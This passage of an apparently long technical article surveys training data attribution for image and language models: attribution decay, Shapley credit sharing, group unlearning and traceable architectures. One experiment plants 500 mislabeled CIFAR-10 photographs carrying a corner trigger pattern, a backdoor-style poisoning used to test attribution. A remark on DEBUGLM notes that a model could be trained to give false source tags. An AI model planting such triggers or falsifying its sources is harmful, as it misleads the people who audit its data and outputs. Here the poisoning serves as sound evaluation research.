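| Prompts naming a digit | Digits | 256 and 8,192 | 10⁻¹³ |
| Fixed proportion removed | Digits | 256 and 8,192 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Fixed number of passes through the data | Faces | 10,627 and 162,770 | 0.002 |

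The most informative check kept the omitted proportion fixed. Dai and Gifford divided the digits into 96 random groups and omitted one group at a time. Each omission removed two or three digits from a set of 256 and about 85 from a set of 8,192, yet the pictures changed less with the larger set. So the decay can't be due only to each unit becoming a smaller share of the data. Both ensembles also trained on the same collection, so differences between kinds of pictures can't explain the result.

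The radius fell as the training set grew, even though it is defined as the largest change, which would tend to make it rise. A larger training set usually has more units, and the largest of 8,192 changes will tend to exceed the largest of 256 if the changes are otherwise similar. Dai and Gifford also checked the smaller changes and found that the effect of a typical omission declined too, though less clearly.

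The result doesn't seem to depend on a single measure of distance. In the 2024 version, the decline was uncertain on two measures based on DINOv2, another image model, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.14. The 2026 study used a somewhat different set of ensembles and found a significant decline on DINOv2 as well. But these p-values only test whether the radius falls, not how far it falls or whether the remaining change would matter to an artist.

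### When the closest match is not the cause

The obvious way to trace a generated picture is to look for the most similar training image. Dai and Gifford tested this by leaving out the matched artist's works and generating the picture again. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose nearest match was *Man in Prayer*, which may be by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the picture changed significantly. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose nearest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by Thomas Jones. Without Jones's works, the picture stayed largely the same.

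If the new picture still has the same nearest match even though the model never trained on that match, Dai and Gifford count the attribution as false. They adjust for matches that change by chance:

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂.

Here p₁ is how often the match stays the same after the matched unit is omitted, and p₂ is how often it does after a random other unit is omitted. Suppose p₁ is 72% and p₂ is 90%. Chance alone then changes the match 10% of the time, so the estimated rate is 0.72/0.90, or 80%. The formula assumes that chance changes are unrelated to whether the attribution was correct.

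The false attribution rate was higher for ensembles trained on more data. Dai and Gifford also trained long series of ensembles on growing sets of digit and clothing images, and generated 1,024 images with each. The rate rose almost without interruption in both series, but at different speeds, so the increase depends on the kind of data as well as the amount.

Paul Melcher, a consultant on image licensing, concludes in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* that with tens of thousands of training images, the nearest match "is almost never the actual cause". Dai and Gifford's test doesn't support a claim that strong. It counts a match as a false attribution if the output didn't need the matched image. If the training set has two near-copies of a drawing, omitting one leaves the other, and the new picture will still resemble the omitted one. The test then counts a false attribution,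 although either drawing may have been enough to produce the picture. The test also covers only matching by resemblance, so it doesn't measure the error rate of methods that use gradients.

### Does averaging hide the effect?

The main experiments used ensembles, and ensembles may be less sensitive to single examples than ordinary models are. Statisticians have long used averaging for exactly this purpose. In bagging, they train many models on random subsets of the data and average the predictions. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove that this protects any learning algorithm with bounded outputs, however unstable it is by itself. If n is the number of examples and each model trains on half of them, then, up to a constant factor,

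share of examples whose removal changes a prediction by more than ε ≤ 1 / (n × ε²).

Ten times as much data reduces the upper limit to a tenth. An ensemble of this kind could therefore show something like attribution decay even if its components would not when trained alone.

The theorem can't account for everything that Dai and Gifford found. It applies to typical examples, while the radius depends on the most influential one. It also needs a very large number of models. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) gives a version for a limited number of models, B, which adds 1/√B to the upper limit on the average change. With 10,000 examples and outputs between 0 and 1, the part of that limit that depends on the amount of data is about 0.005. With 22 models, the added part is 0.21, regardless of the amount of data. So with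 22 models, the theorem doesn't guarantee the small changes that Dai and Gifford saw.

The design of the ensemble affects the radius in two more direct ways. Half the components train on each unit, so anything learned only from that unit enters the average at half strength. This shrinks the radius by about the same factor at every training set size, so it can't produce a downward trend. Switching off 11 of the 22 components also changes the average even if the omitted unit had no effect, because no two groups of components produce exactly the same output. This enlarges the radius, probably most in small training sets, where the components have less data from which to learn common patterns and the pictures are blurry. Part of the measured decay may therefore reflect the components' outputs becoming more similar as the training set grows. This casts doubt on the exact slope of the power law,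 but less on the small radii for large training sets, since differences between components should only increase them.

Only the retraining check avoids ensembles. Dai and Gifford trained one ordinary diffusion model on 256 digits and another on 1,024, then retrained each once per digit, leaving that digit out, for 1,282 models in all. The radius fell here too, so averaging isn't the whole explanation. But two sizes only a factor of four apart can't establish a power law, and the larger is less than a hundredth of the largest set in the main experiments.

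An earlier check in the 2024 version compared two ways of removing training images, switching off components of the ensemble and retraining, using 384 digits and 385 retrained models. For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford listed the eight training images that most resembled it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 of 1,024 pictures when components were switched off and for 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods thus agree with visual resemblance to a similar degree. This doesn't show that they would give the same radius at 162,770 images, and no experiment has compared them at close to that size.

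### From 162,770 images to a billion

Dai and Gifford conclude that finding a single responsible unit is "practically impossible" for contemporary diffusion models. Some of these models have trained on around a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as in Dai and Gifford's largest experiment, a gap Melcher also points out. The 2024 version extended its trend line to 100 million images and predicted differences too small to see, but nobody has measured a radius at that scale.

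The argument for extending the trend is that training data is redundant. Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model learns recur throughout its training set, so the remaining data can replace any removed unit except where data is sparse. The redundancy doesn't seem to require exact copies. Dai and Gifford removed duplicates from the black-and-white digits before training, and 14 outputs were still unattributable, presumably because the remaining digits were similar enough to replace each other.

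If the conjecture is right, removing near-duplicates from a training set could make outputs easier to attribute, even though developers usually do it to prevent memorization. The conjecture also suggests that the total amount of data may be the wrong measure. A billion images might include only three photographs of a particular village, so a picture of that village would depend on sparse data, however many other images the model had trained on. Outputs like this one could remain traceable even as the average radius kept falling.

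Redundancy also limits what we can learn about a famous work by omitting a file from training. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, raises the example of removing everything by David Hockney from a training set. Dai called such scenarios speculative, but said that a model could still generate something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of the painting remained in the data, such as parodies or photographs with the painting in the background. Melcher criticizes the press coverage on the same grounds, arguing that removing a file from the data doesn't remove the work, which survives in reproductions and descriptions. In a case like this, the output has a source in the ordinary sense, even though no single file is necessary for it. The omission test is accurate about the file but could mislead someone who wanted to know about the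 painting.

MIT acknowledges that it is an open question whether attribution decays in language models. Dai and Gifford think it likely, since redundancy is a property of the data and not of the type of model. Text is also very repetitive. But the result would depend on what counts as a change. Removing one document might lower the probability of "Hawaii" from 64% to 63% without changing the printed answer. The radius would then be zero if measured by the words alone, but a method that tracks probabilities would still find an effect.

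### Small effects can still have an order

Attribution decay is compatible with the claim that every output's causes are computable, since an effect can be small and still be definite. The metagradient experiments with MAGIC removed at least 1% of the training data at a time rather than single examples, and many small effects can add up to a large one.

Dai and Gifford use the same distinction to explain why researchers keep publishing promising attribution methods for a task they consider close to impossible. Most tests of these methods remove a large amount of influential data at once. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, the researchers removed the 1,000 training images that their method ranked as most influential for a generated picture, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the picture again from the same noise. Over 60 pictures, the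 method found sets of images whose removal visibly distorted the result, which shows that the 1,000 images mattered together but not that any one of them did.

Researchers have continued to search for individual influences since Dai and Gifford's study. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, agree that a change in loss doesn't necessarily mean a change in the generated picture, a weakness of many earlier methods. They instead estimate how much removing one training image would change the model's noise predictions for noisy versions of the picture. A fast version of their method ranks the training images in milliseconds. The ranking can be accurate even if every effect is too small to see. It could help select a group of images for closer study, but ranking first wouldn't make an image the source of the picture.

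### Memorized copies and larger groups

Dai and Gifford accept that some outputs of large models have a source. They cite earlier research on image generators trained on around a billion images, which found that about one output in a million was a near-identical copy of a training image. At that rate, a service that generated ten million pictures a day would produce about ten copies. Their averages give little information about these rare cases, which are often the ones people most want to trace.

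They propose avoiding them by measuring the radius of each picture and generating new ones until one has a sufficiently small radius. With an ensemble, this requires no retraining. The method guarantees that no single unit was needed for the picture, which could matter in copyright disputes, but the picture may still look like a particular work, as the Hockney example shows.

Dai and Gifford also limit their claim to single units and accept that methods for groups can be useful. The largest possible group, the whole training set, is responsible for every output, but saying so is uninformative. They ask whether some smaller grouping would avoid attribution decay, and infer from their results that it would have to be broader than a person or an artist. The group's contents matter as well as its size. Omitting 85 random digits from 8,192 had less effect than omitting two or three from 256, but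 in the 2024 version, omitting every example of one digit made the model draw that digit less often, and retraining gave a comparable result. After a random omission, many similar images remain to replace the missing ones, but none remain when every image of one kind is omitted.

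## The case for crediting groups and shares of the data

Some researchers would divide the credit for an output among sets of training examples. They accept that removing one document often changes nothing, but they think the document may still have contributed. Suppose ten documents state where Obama was born, and a model learns the fact if its training data includes any one of them. Each document's leave-one-out effect is then zero, but retraining without all ten removes the fact, so together they are responsible for the answer. On this view, the zero shows only that each document was redundant.

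### Causes that fail the removal test

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. A test that removes one fire at a time would count neither as a cause, because the house would still have burned.

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on what would have happened without the cause, but he held that this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation, not necessary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Suppose one assassin shoots a dictator while a second stands ready to fire if the first doesn't. The first assassin caused the death, though the dictator would have died anyway. Lewis was less sure about cases like the two fires, where neither cause acts before the other, and thought people had no clear judgments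 about them. On this view, failing the removal test doesn't show whether a document was a cause.

Courts have had to decide such cases anyway. They usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts depart from this test when two culpable people each do enough to cause the harm, and hold both liable. They also impose liability when any two of three acts would have been enough, so that no single act was necessary. But finding someone liable doesn't settle how large their share is, and courts commonly hold each person liable for all of a harm that several acts combined to cause.

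### Dividing the credit

The usual way to calculate shares is the Shapley value, from game theory. Suppose the ten documents are added to the training data one at a time, in random order, and each gets credit for whatever changes when it is added. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

Let v(S) be 1 if a model trained on the documents in set S, along with all the other data, knows the fact, and 0 if it doesn't. With n documents, the share of document i is

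share(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of documents in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the documents in S come before i in a random order. In the example, a document changes the result only if it comes first, when S is empty. The fraction is then 0! × 9!/10!, so each document gets one tenth.

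The Shapley value is popular because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, as *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) explains:

- A document that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Two documents that always make the same difference get the same share.
- If the query is a sum of two other queries, a document's share is the sum of its shares for those two.
- The shares add up to the value of the whole set.

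Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove a general version of the ten-document result. They consider groups of interchangeable examples in which any one example teaches as much as the whole group. In any group of two or more, every leave-one-out effect is zero, while the Shapley value splits the group's worth equally among its members. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a small artificial dataset arranged in clusters. Only the point that was alone in its cluster had a leave-one-out value above zero, and Shapley values were smaller in larger clusters.

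Now suppose the model learns Obama's birthplace only if its training data includes at least three of the documents. Removing one still changes nothing. A document now makes the difference when it comes third, which happens in a tenth of the orders. The Shapley values are therefore still one tenth each, even though removing the fact now takes only eight deletions instead of ten.

### The cost of exact shares

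Calculating the shares exactly can require training a model on every subset of the documents. A set of n documents has 2ⁿ subsets, since each document is either in or out. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. If someone knew in advance that the ten documents were interchangeable, 11 models would be enough, one for each subset size from zero to ten, but this is rarely known about real documents.

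Sampling random orders reduces the computation needed, but Deng and colleagues find that the number of models these methods must train still grows at least in proportion to the number of units. Sampling also weakens the second axiom, because two identical documents can get slightly different shares by chance. *Local Shapley* (2026) describes another shortcut, which uses only the training points relevant to a given prediction.

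Another option is to use fewer, larger units. Ghorbani and Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019) applies the same procedure to groups, which could be patients of similar age and gender for a model that predicts heart disease. Crediting ten publishers would require 1,024 training runs, however many documents each owned. That would still be far too many for a large model. At 50 hours per run, the time estimated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model on ten thousand chips, the calculation would take almost six years.

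### Removing a whole group

To test only whether a group mattered, one can remove the whole group without deciding each member's share. Removing all ten documents together makes the model lose the fact. This requires one retraining per group instead of one per combination of groups.

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, avoid even those retrainings by using unlearning, which means fine-tuning a finished model to behave as though it had never trained on certain data. Their method, for image generators, has three steps:

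1. Copy the full model once for each group.
2. Fine-tune each copy to forget its group. For a model without text prompts, this means training it on noisy versions of the group's images, but with similar images from outside the group as the targets. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to its predictions for the remaining data.
3. Compare how well the full model and each copy explain the generated picture.

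The comparison uses the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is a lower limit on the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a picture:

score of a group = ELBO from the full model − ELBO from the copy that forgot the group.

A positive score means the picture is less likely without the group. The copies don't depend on the picture, so a developer can make them in advance.

Murata and colleagues first tested GUDA on CIFAR-10, treating its ten classes, such as cats and trucks, as the groups. GUDA's top class matched the top class from retraining for 72.7% of 2,048 generated pictures. Visual similarity matched retraining for 66.2%, and DAS, a gradient-based method, for 71.6%. GUDA's main advantage over DAS was therefore speed. It took about 2 hours, compared with 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining.

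Artistic styles were harder. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 60 styles and tried to identify the most influential of 16 of them for each of 320 pictures. GUDA picked the same style as retraining for 45.6% of the pictures, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity and about 6% for random guessing. The retrained models also all started from the same pretrained version of Stable Diffusion, so they all kept whatever it had already learned about a style. In both tests, GUDA's ranking of the groups correlated only weakly with the ranking from retraining (about 0.25), so the method is better at finding the most influential group than at ordering the rest.

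Grouping doesn't remove redundancy. If five of the ten documents are on one website and five on another, removing either website leaves the fact in the training data. The attribution decay that Dai and Gifford found for whole artists suggests this happens in practice. Someone therefore has to know which documents teach the same thing before grouping them.

### The smallest set that changes the output

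One can also search for the smallest set of examples whose removal changes the output, instead of choosing the groups in advance. If any one of the ten documents is enough to produce the output, that set is all ten. If the model needs at least three, removing any eight changes the output, and there are 45 ways to choose the eight. Each document belongs to 36 of these sets, so finding one set gives no reason to credit its eight documents over the other two.

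A dataset of 1,000 documents has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, too many to test by trial and error. Datamodels, a technique from 2022, narrow the search. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear function that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its subset. They can use the function to choose sets to remove and check those choices by retraining.

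A linear function works poorly when the data is highly redundant. If each random subset includes each of the ten documents with probability one half, only one subset in 1,024 lacks all of them. The best linear fit gives each document a weight of 1/512, so it predicts that removing all ten would lower the chance of knowing the fact by about 2 percentage points, when the real drop is 100. Smaller subsets would lack all ten more often, but models trained on much less data may behave differently.

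Later methods start from the output. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) make a copy of an image generator unlearn the generated picture while it continues to train on the original data. They then score each training image by how much worse the copy has become at removing noise from it. This suits redundant data, since making a model forget Obama's birthplace should raise its loss on all ten documents that state it. But the loss would also rise on an eleventh document that stated the fact and was never in the training data. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't establish causation, though earlier experiments found that its scores correlate with the effect of unlearning the training images themselves.

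To test the method, they generated 20 pictures in each round, removed the top 2% of the training images for each, and trained a new model from scratch. They then regenerated the pictures from the same noise and compared the changes with those after removing the same number of images at random. The figures below give the probability that a picture changed more after targeted removal than after random removal, averaged over four measures of similarity. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

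| Training images | Mirrored unlearning | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.897 | 0.786 |
| Artworks (ArtBench10) | 0.843 | 0.762 |
| Photographs with captions (COCO) | 0.757 | 0.720 |

Pictures looked very similar even after the model lost a random 40% of its training images, which is direct evidence that the data contained a lot of redundancy. The targeted removals show that certain images matter much more than random ones, but not how few must be removed to change a picture. The removal size was fixed at 2%, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, and each new model lacked the images chosen for all 20 pictures, so some of the change in one picture may come from removals meant for another.

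### Information lost when a set is missing

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* measures a set's contribution by how much less certain the prediction would be without it. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is higher when an outcome is harder to predict. The information loss for a set S is

information loss(S) = entropy of the prediction without S − entropy with all the data.

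Suppose each of the ten documents is a separate noisy measurement of the same unknown number. If the number's variance starts at 1 and each measurement's error also has a variance of 1, the number's variance falls to 1/2 after one measurement and 1/11 after ten. For a bell-shaped distribution, the information lost by removing documents is half the natural logarithm of the variance after removal divided by the variance before. Removing one of the ten documents loses ½ ln(11/10), or 0.048, while removing all ten loses ½ ln 11, or 1.20. The ten separate losses add up to only 0.48, so scoring the documents together captures information that adding their individual scores misses.

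A trained network normally gives one fixed prediction without this kind of uncertainty, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian process built from the network's gradients. This statistical model attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Finding the best set exactly is still too hard, so the method picks examples one at a time. A faster version, information gain, measures how much a set would reduce the uncertainty if it were the only training data. Each choice accounts for the earlier ones, so a near-copy of a chosen example adds less. This is useful for finding a varied set of sources, but less useful for paying the people who wrote ten documents that say the same thing.

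In one experiment, the researchers removed the top-ranked images for individual predictions and retrained until the predictions became wrong. On clothing images, the information-based rankings produced more errors than the competing methods at every removal size. On small photographs, TRAK came close to the information-based rankings. On a language task, an influence-function method did better than they did when few examples were removed.

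These results show that the removed examples mattered but, as the researchers point out, not which examples drove the original prediction. To test that, they planted 500 altered photographs in CIFAR-10, 50 for each class, with a small pattern in one corner and a wrong label. When the resulting model mislabeled a test image with the pattern, they checked how many of the 50 relevant photographs were among a method's top 50. Information loss found all of them. The influence-function method found 5.8%, and TRAK found 0.9%, about the same as random selection. But a simple comparison of the network's internal features found 98.5%, so the test shows little advantage for information loss over similarity.

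They also chose 500 training images with each method and trained new models on only those images. Models trained on the images chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random choice and 15.7% for TRAK. Information loss did much worse than information gain. So the examples whose removal most damages a prediction are not necessarily the best ones to learn from.

Information loss also doesn't account for the labels of the training examples, because uncertainty under the Gaussian process depends on which inputs the model was trained on, not on the answers attached to them. A sentence giving Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and one giving it as Kenya could therefore get the same score. The score shows that a source is relevant to the question, but not whether it pushed the model toward its answer.

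### Different rules give different shares

One objection to shares is that they depend on the rule as well as the data. Deng and colleagues describe several alternatives to the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value gives every subset of the other documents equal weight. Beta Shapley has adjustable weights, and its creators recommend emphasizing small subsets because a document's effect on a large one is often too small to measure. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes another rule, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which sets a cause's responsibility at 1/(N + 1). Here N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. For the ten documents, the rules give each document these scores:

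| Rule | One document is enough | At least three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley | 10% | 10% |
| Banzhaf | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Beta Shapley, with parameters 4 and 1 | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Chockler and Halpern | 10% | 12.5% |

Only the Shapley scores add up to 100% in both columns. When the model needs three of the documents, their scores rise 36-fold under the Banzhaf value and fall by almost half under Beta Shapley. All the figures are exact, so none of these differences come from estimation error.

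Defenders can reply that the rule should depend on the purpose. If the shares are for dividing a payment, they should add up to the whole, which favors the Shapley value. Someone who only wants to rank documents doesn't need the shares to add up, and Deng and colleagues report that the Banzhaf value keeps its ranking best when training is noisy. Some evidence also suggests that people hold someone responsible even when removing that person's contribution would change nothing. In an experiment that *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes, teams won or lost depending on how accurately their members counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's rule predicted people's ratings of each member's responsibility better than a simple removal test did.

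Bai and Zhi object to giving a document one fixed score, at least for choosing training data. A document that is valuable when nothing else covers its subject becomes nearly worthless once a similar document is present. In one of their tests, ten examples had to cover ten groups of data. The examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups on average, while choosing each example for what it added to the earlier choices covered 9.7. This objection is strong against ranking data by shares, but weaker against dividing credit for an existing model, because its training set is fixed.

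### Copies and the choice of unit

The Shapley value also rewards copying. If one of the ten authors posts nine more copies of their document, there are 19 documents, and the author's share rises from 10% to 10/19, or 53%. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a company that copies a whole dataset and adds nothing gets half the value, because the Shapley value treats originals and copies alike.

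The paper's remedy is to stop treating identical data equally. If the calculation includes only orders in which originals come before their copies, a copy adds nothing when it arrives and gets no credit. This requires a record of which document came first. Assigning credit by author is simpler. It stops people from gaining credit by posting more copies under the same name, but not from gaining it by posting copies under new names.

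The choice of unit changes honest authors' shares too. Suppose one person wrote five of the ten documents and five other people wrote one each. The first author gets 50% if credit is split equally among documents, but about 17%, the same as everyone else, if it is split equally among authors. Neither division is a mistake, but the first author has good reason to prefer the split by document, and the others the split by author.

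Groups can also overlap. One document may belong to an author, a publisher and a website, so adding up the effects of removing each group's data would count it three times. GUDA requires groups that don't overlap, and Murata and colleagues leave overlapping groups to future work. A contract could specify who gets credit for each document, but this would be a decision about ownership rather than a finding about the model.

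### A share is not proof of use

Suppose the model reads the ten documents one after another and learns the fact completely from the first. Its loss on the other nine is then almost zero, so they barely change the model. This is like the case of the two assassins, where the second never had to fire. The Shapley value still gives each document a tenth of the credit, because it depends only on what models learn from different sets of documents, not on what happened in this training run. TracIn follows the actual training run, so it would give nearly all the credit to the first document.

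Defenders reasonably reply that paying one author for coming first would be arbitrary, since the order of the documents is usually the result of random shuffling. But that reply doesn't help someone who wants to know what happened in a particular run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts hold the person whose act took effect liable, but not the person whose act would have been enough if the other hadn't come first.

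A share also cannot establish that a document was in the training data, because the calculation starts from a list of that data and divides credit among the items on it. An author who suspects that a developer used their book without permission must first show that the book belongs on the list.

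## The case for building models that record their sources

Ordinary training adds the effects of every document to the same parameters and keeps no record of which document changed what. Researchers use metagradients and influence functions to try to separate those effects afterwards. Some would instead design the model so that its outputs can still be traced to their sources after training. Dai and Gifford's diffusion ensembles, which can drop an artist's works by switching off some components, do this for small image generators. For language models, so far there is a theory of what such a model should guarantee and a few systems that record sources in very different ways.

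### When a source can go uncredited

*Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) starts from the rule that human authors should credit an earlier work unless they could have produced the same result without knowing about it. The paper quotes a US Supreme Court opinion about two poets who write identical poems, each unaware of the other. Both poems count as original because neither poet copied, even though a text search would match them.

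Livni and colleagues turn this rule into a requirement called counterfactual credit attribution. A learning algorithm has to return a model together with a list of credited training examples. For every example i, either the algorithm always credits it, or

results with all the data, when i goes uncredited ≈ results without i.

The ≈ sign means that the probability of any result with the example and without it can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if a result has a 20% chance without the example, its chance with the example must be between about 18% and 22%.

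This is a leave-one-out test for every training example the algorithm leaves off its list. The test doesn't apply to examples on the list, so an algorithm can pass by listing its entire training set, and the hard part is keeping the list short.

### A short list that determines the model

Suppose an algorithm finds the cutoff between low and high numbers. In its training data, 1, 2 and 4 are low, and 8 and 9 are high. It puts the cutoff at 6, halfway between the highest low number and the lowest high one. It needs to record only the 4 and the 8 as sources, because removing any or all of the other numbers leaves the cutoff at 6. Removing the 4 would move it to 5.

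In a stable compression scheme, every dataset has a small subset that produces the same model as the whole, and adding any of the other examples to that subset doesn't change the model. Support vector machines, which separate two classes of points, work this way in many dimensions because only the points at the edge of the gap between the classes determine the boundary.

Livni and colleagues prove that a short list is enough for every class of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points for which the rules can produce every possible labeling. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can label a single point either low or high but can't label the smaller of two points high and the larger one low. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3. For VC dimension d and n training examples, the algorithm credits at most a constant times d × log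 n examples and meets the requirement with ε and δ both zero. Increasing the training set from a thousand examples to a million only doubles this limit.

The algorithm in the proof is a version of AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules. It fits each rule to a few examples drawn at random, then gives more weight to the examples the rules get wrong, so later draws favor them. The credited list contains the examples it drew. An example it never drew didn't shape any rule, and removing it doesn't change the relative odds of drawing the others.

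The theorem covers algorithms that sort inputs into two classes, and it assumes that one of the rules the algorithm can choose from fits the data perfectly. It shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that ordinary neural network training is one. The limit also becomes useless for large networks. Their VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so with billions of parameters, d × log n can exceed the number of training documents. The algorithm could then credit every document and still be within the limit. Livni and colleagues leave open whether the list has to grow with n at all.

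Even a short list would credit sources for the whole model rather than for a single output. Someone who asked where "Hawaii" came from would get the same list as someone who asked about photosynthesis.

### Prototypes between the data and the output

A language model summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer converts this into a score for each possible next token. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, insert an extra step. Their architecture, PRISM, compares the hidden state with a bank of learned prototypes, which are lists of numbers of the same length. It keeps only the most similar ones, 32 out of 16,384 in one of the largest models. The scores for the next token are then

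scores = Σ aᵢ × W(pᵢ) + W(r),

where pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its similarity to the hidden state, W is the last layer, and r is the part of the hidden state that the prototypes leave unexplained.

During training, extra terms in the loss pull each prototype toward the hidden state of a real passage, and each hidden state toward its nearest prototype, so a prototype ends up at the center of a group of similar passages. In one model, a prototype becomes active after text such as "The Riverwalk in San" and makes "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio" more likely as the next word.

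The prototypes cause the output, at least at the last step. In a small PRISM model, removing them raised the loss by about 8.1, compared with 0.6 for removing the unexplained part. In another test, Ley and colleagues picked 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and subtracted five times their contribution from the scores. Another language model rated the sexual content of the resulting text from 0 to 2. The average rating fell from 0.67 to 0.15, and the quality of the text stayed the same.

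The link from a prototype to particular training passages is weaker. Ley and colleagues estimate it with an influence function that covers only the prototypes and treats the rest of the network as fixed. This makes it fast, and on a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, it took about 1/470 as long per query as EK-FAC. But the earlier layers, which determine which prototypes become active, also learn from the training data. If a place-name prototype raised the score of "Hawaii", the estimate wouldn't identify which document trained the network to activate that prototype after Obama's name.

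To check PRISM's estimates, Ley and colleagues compared its ranking of training passages with EK-FAC's for five query texts and found substantial overlap. They use EK-FAC as a reference and "not as ground truth". That caution is justified, because EK-FAC did no better than chance at predicting the effects of removing training data in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B. Agreement with EK-FAC is therefore weak evidence that a passage mattered. Retraining without the top-ranked passages would be a stronger test, and Ley and colleagues call retraining studies an important next step.

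### A source learned as a label

A model can also learn to report where its answers come from. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives every dataset a tag. The model trains on each example both in its ordinary form and with a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. A developer can later put the marker before any question, and the model will add a tag to its answer.

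Mo and colleagues tried this by further training two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B, on five datasets. On held-out questions from those datasets, both models produced the right tag about 96% of the time on average. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at about 98%.

The right tag in this test is the dataset that the question belongs to. A model can therefore score well by recognizing what kind of question it is, whether or not that dataset taught it the answer. The results for Qwen-3-8B show how far apart the two can be:

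| Dataset | Right tag | Good answers before this training | Good answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (invented authors) | 92% | 8% | 97% |
| ChatDoctor (medical questions) | 98% | 13% | 90% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 98% | 10% | 70% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90% | 14% | 88% |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 100% | 77% | 78% |

For TOFU, the tag probably identifies the cause correctly, because the authors in the dataset are fictional and the model could answer very few questions about them before training on it. The tag also seems to depend on more than the wording, since both models got it right for every new question that Mo and colleagues generated by recombining facts about these authors.

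For WMDP, the tag probably gives the wrong cause most of the time. The model could already answer 77% of the questions before it trained on any WMDP data, so it must have learned most of the answers during pretraining. But the pretraining data had no tags, and the model attributed every answer to WMDP.

A test with two sources supports the same conclusion. Mo and colleagues trained the models on questions about separate text fragments, each with its own tag, then asked questions that required two fragments. They sampled ten outputs per question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. Both models succeeded more than 99% of the time, but Llama-3-8B answered only 30% of the questions correctly and Qwen-3-8B 21%. The models could identify the relevant sources even when they failed to use them to answer correctly.

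The tags can still be useful to a developer. If the developer puts a dataset's tag in front of a question, the model refuses to answer nearly all questions of that dataset's kind and almost no others. But this only hides what the model learned. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to produce false tags.

### A source that resembles the output

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, a company that also worked on PRISM. Steerling generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Before scoring possible tokens, it splits the hidden state into contributions from more than 33,000 named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones, and a remainder. These contributions add up exactly to each token's score, so a developer can calculate how much a concept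 such as tourism raised or lowered that score.

The training data is not part of that sum. To find sources for a passage of output, the system averages the passage's hidden states, and a small network translates the average into the format of a separate text-embedding model. The system then searches about 11 billion stored training passages for the closest matches. Madsen and colleagues describe this as "Similarity not causation". They acknowledge that the scores don't come from the model's own computation, and that estimating causal effects with influence functions would be intractable at this scale.

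They report that the search works 96.8% of the time. To get this figure, they took 1,000 passages that were already in the index, searched for each, and counted how often it appeared among its own top ten results. They needed this test because they had compressed each entry from 4,096 bytes to 64, which could have made entries hard to find. The test doesn't measure how well the small network translates Steerling's outputs, or whether the passages the search finds influenced those outputs. Chang and colleagues' comparison of BM25 and TrackStar is a reason for caution about influence, since the passages that best matched a fact were often not the ones that affected their model most.

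### Ten documents in a traceable model

All of these designs still face the problem of redundancy, because it comes from the data. Given the ten interchangeable documents about Obama's birthplace, an algorithm could satisfy counterfactual credit attribution while crediting one and ignoring the other nine, since removing those nine wouldn't change the model. Nine authors would then go unpaid, even though crediting any one of them instead would have been equally correct.

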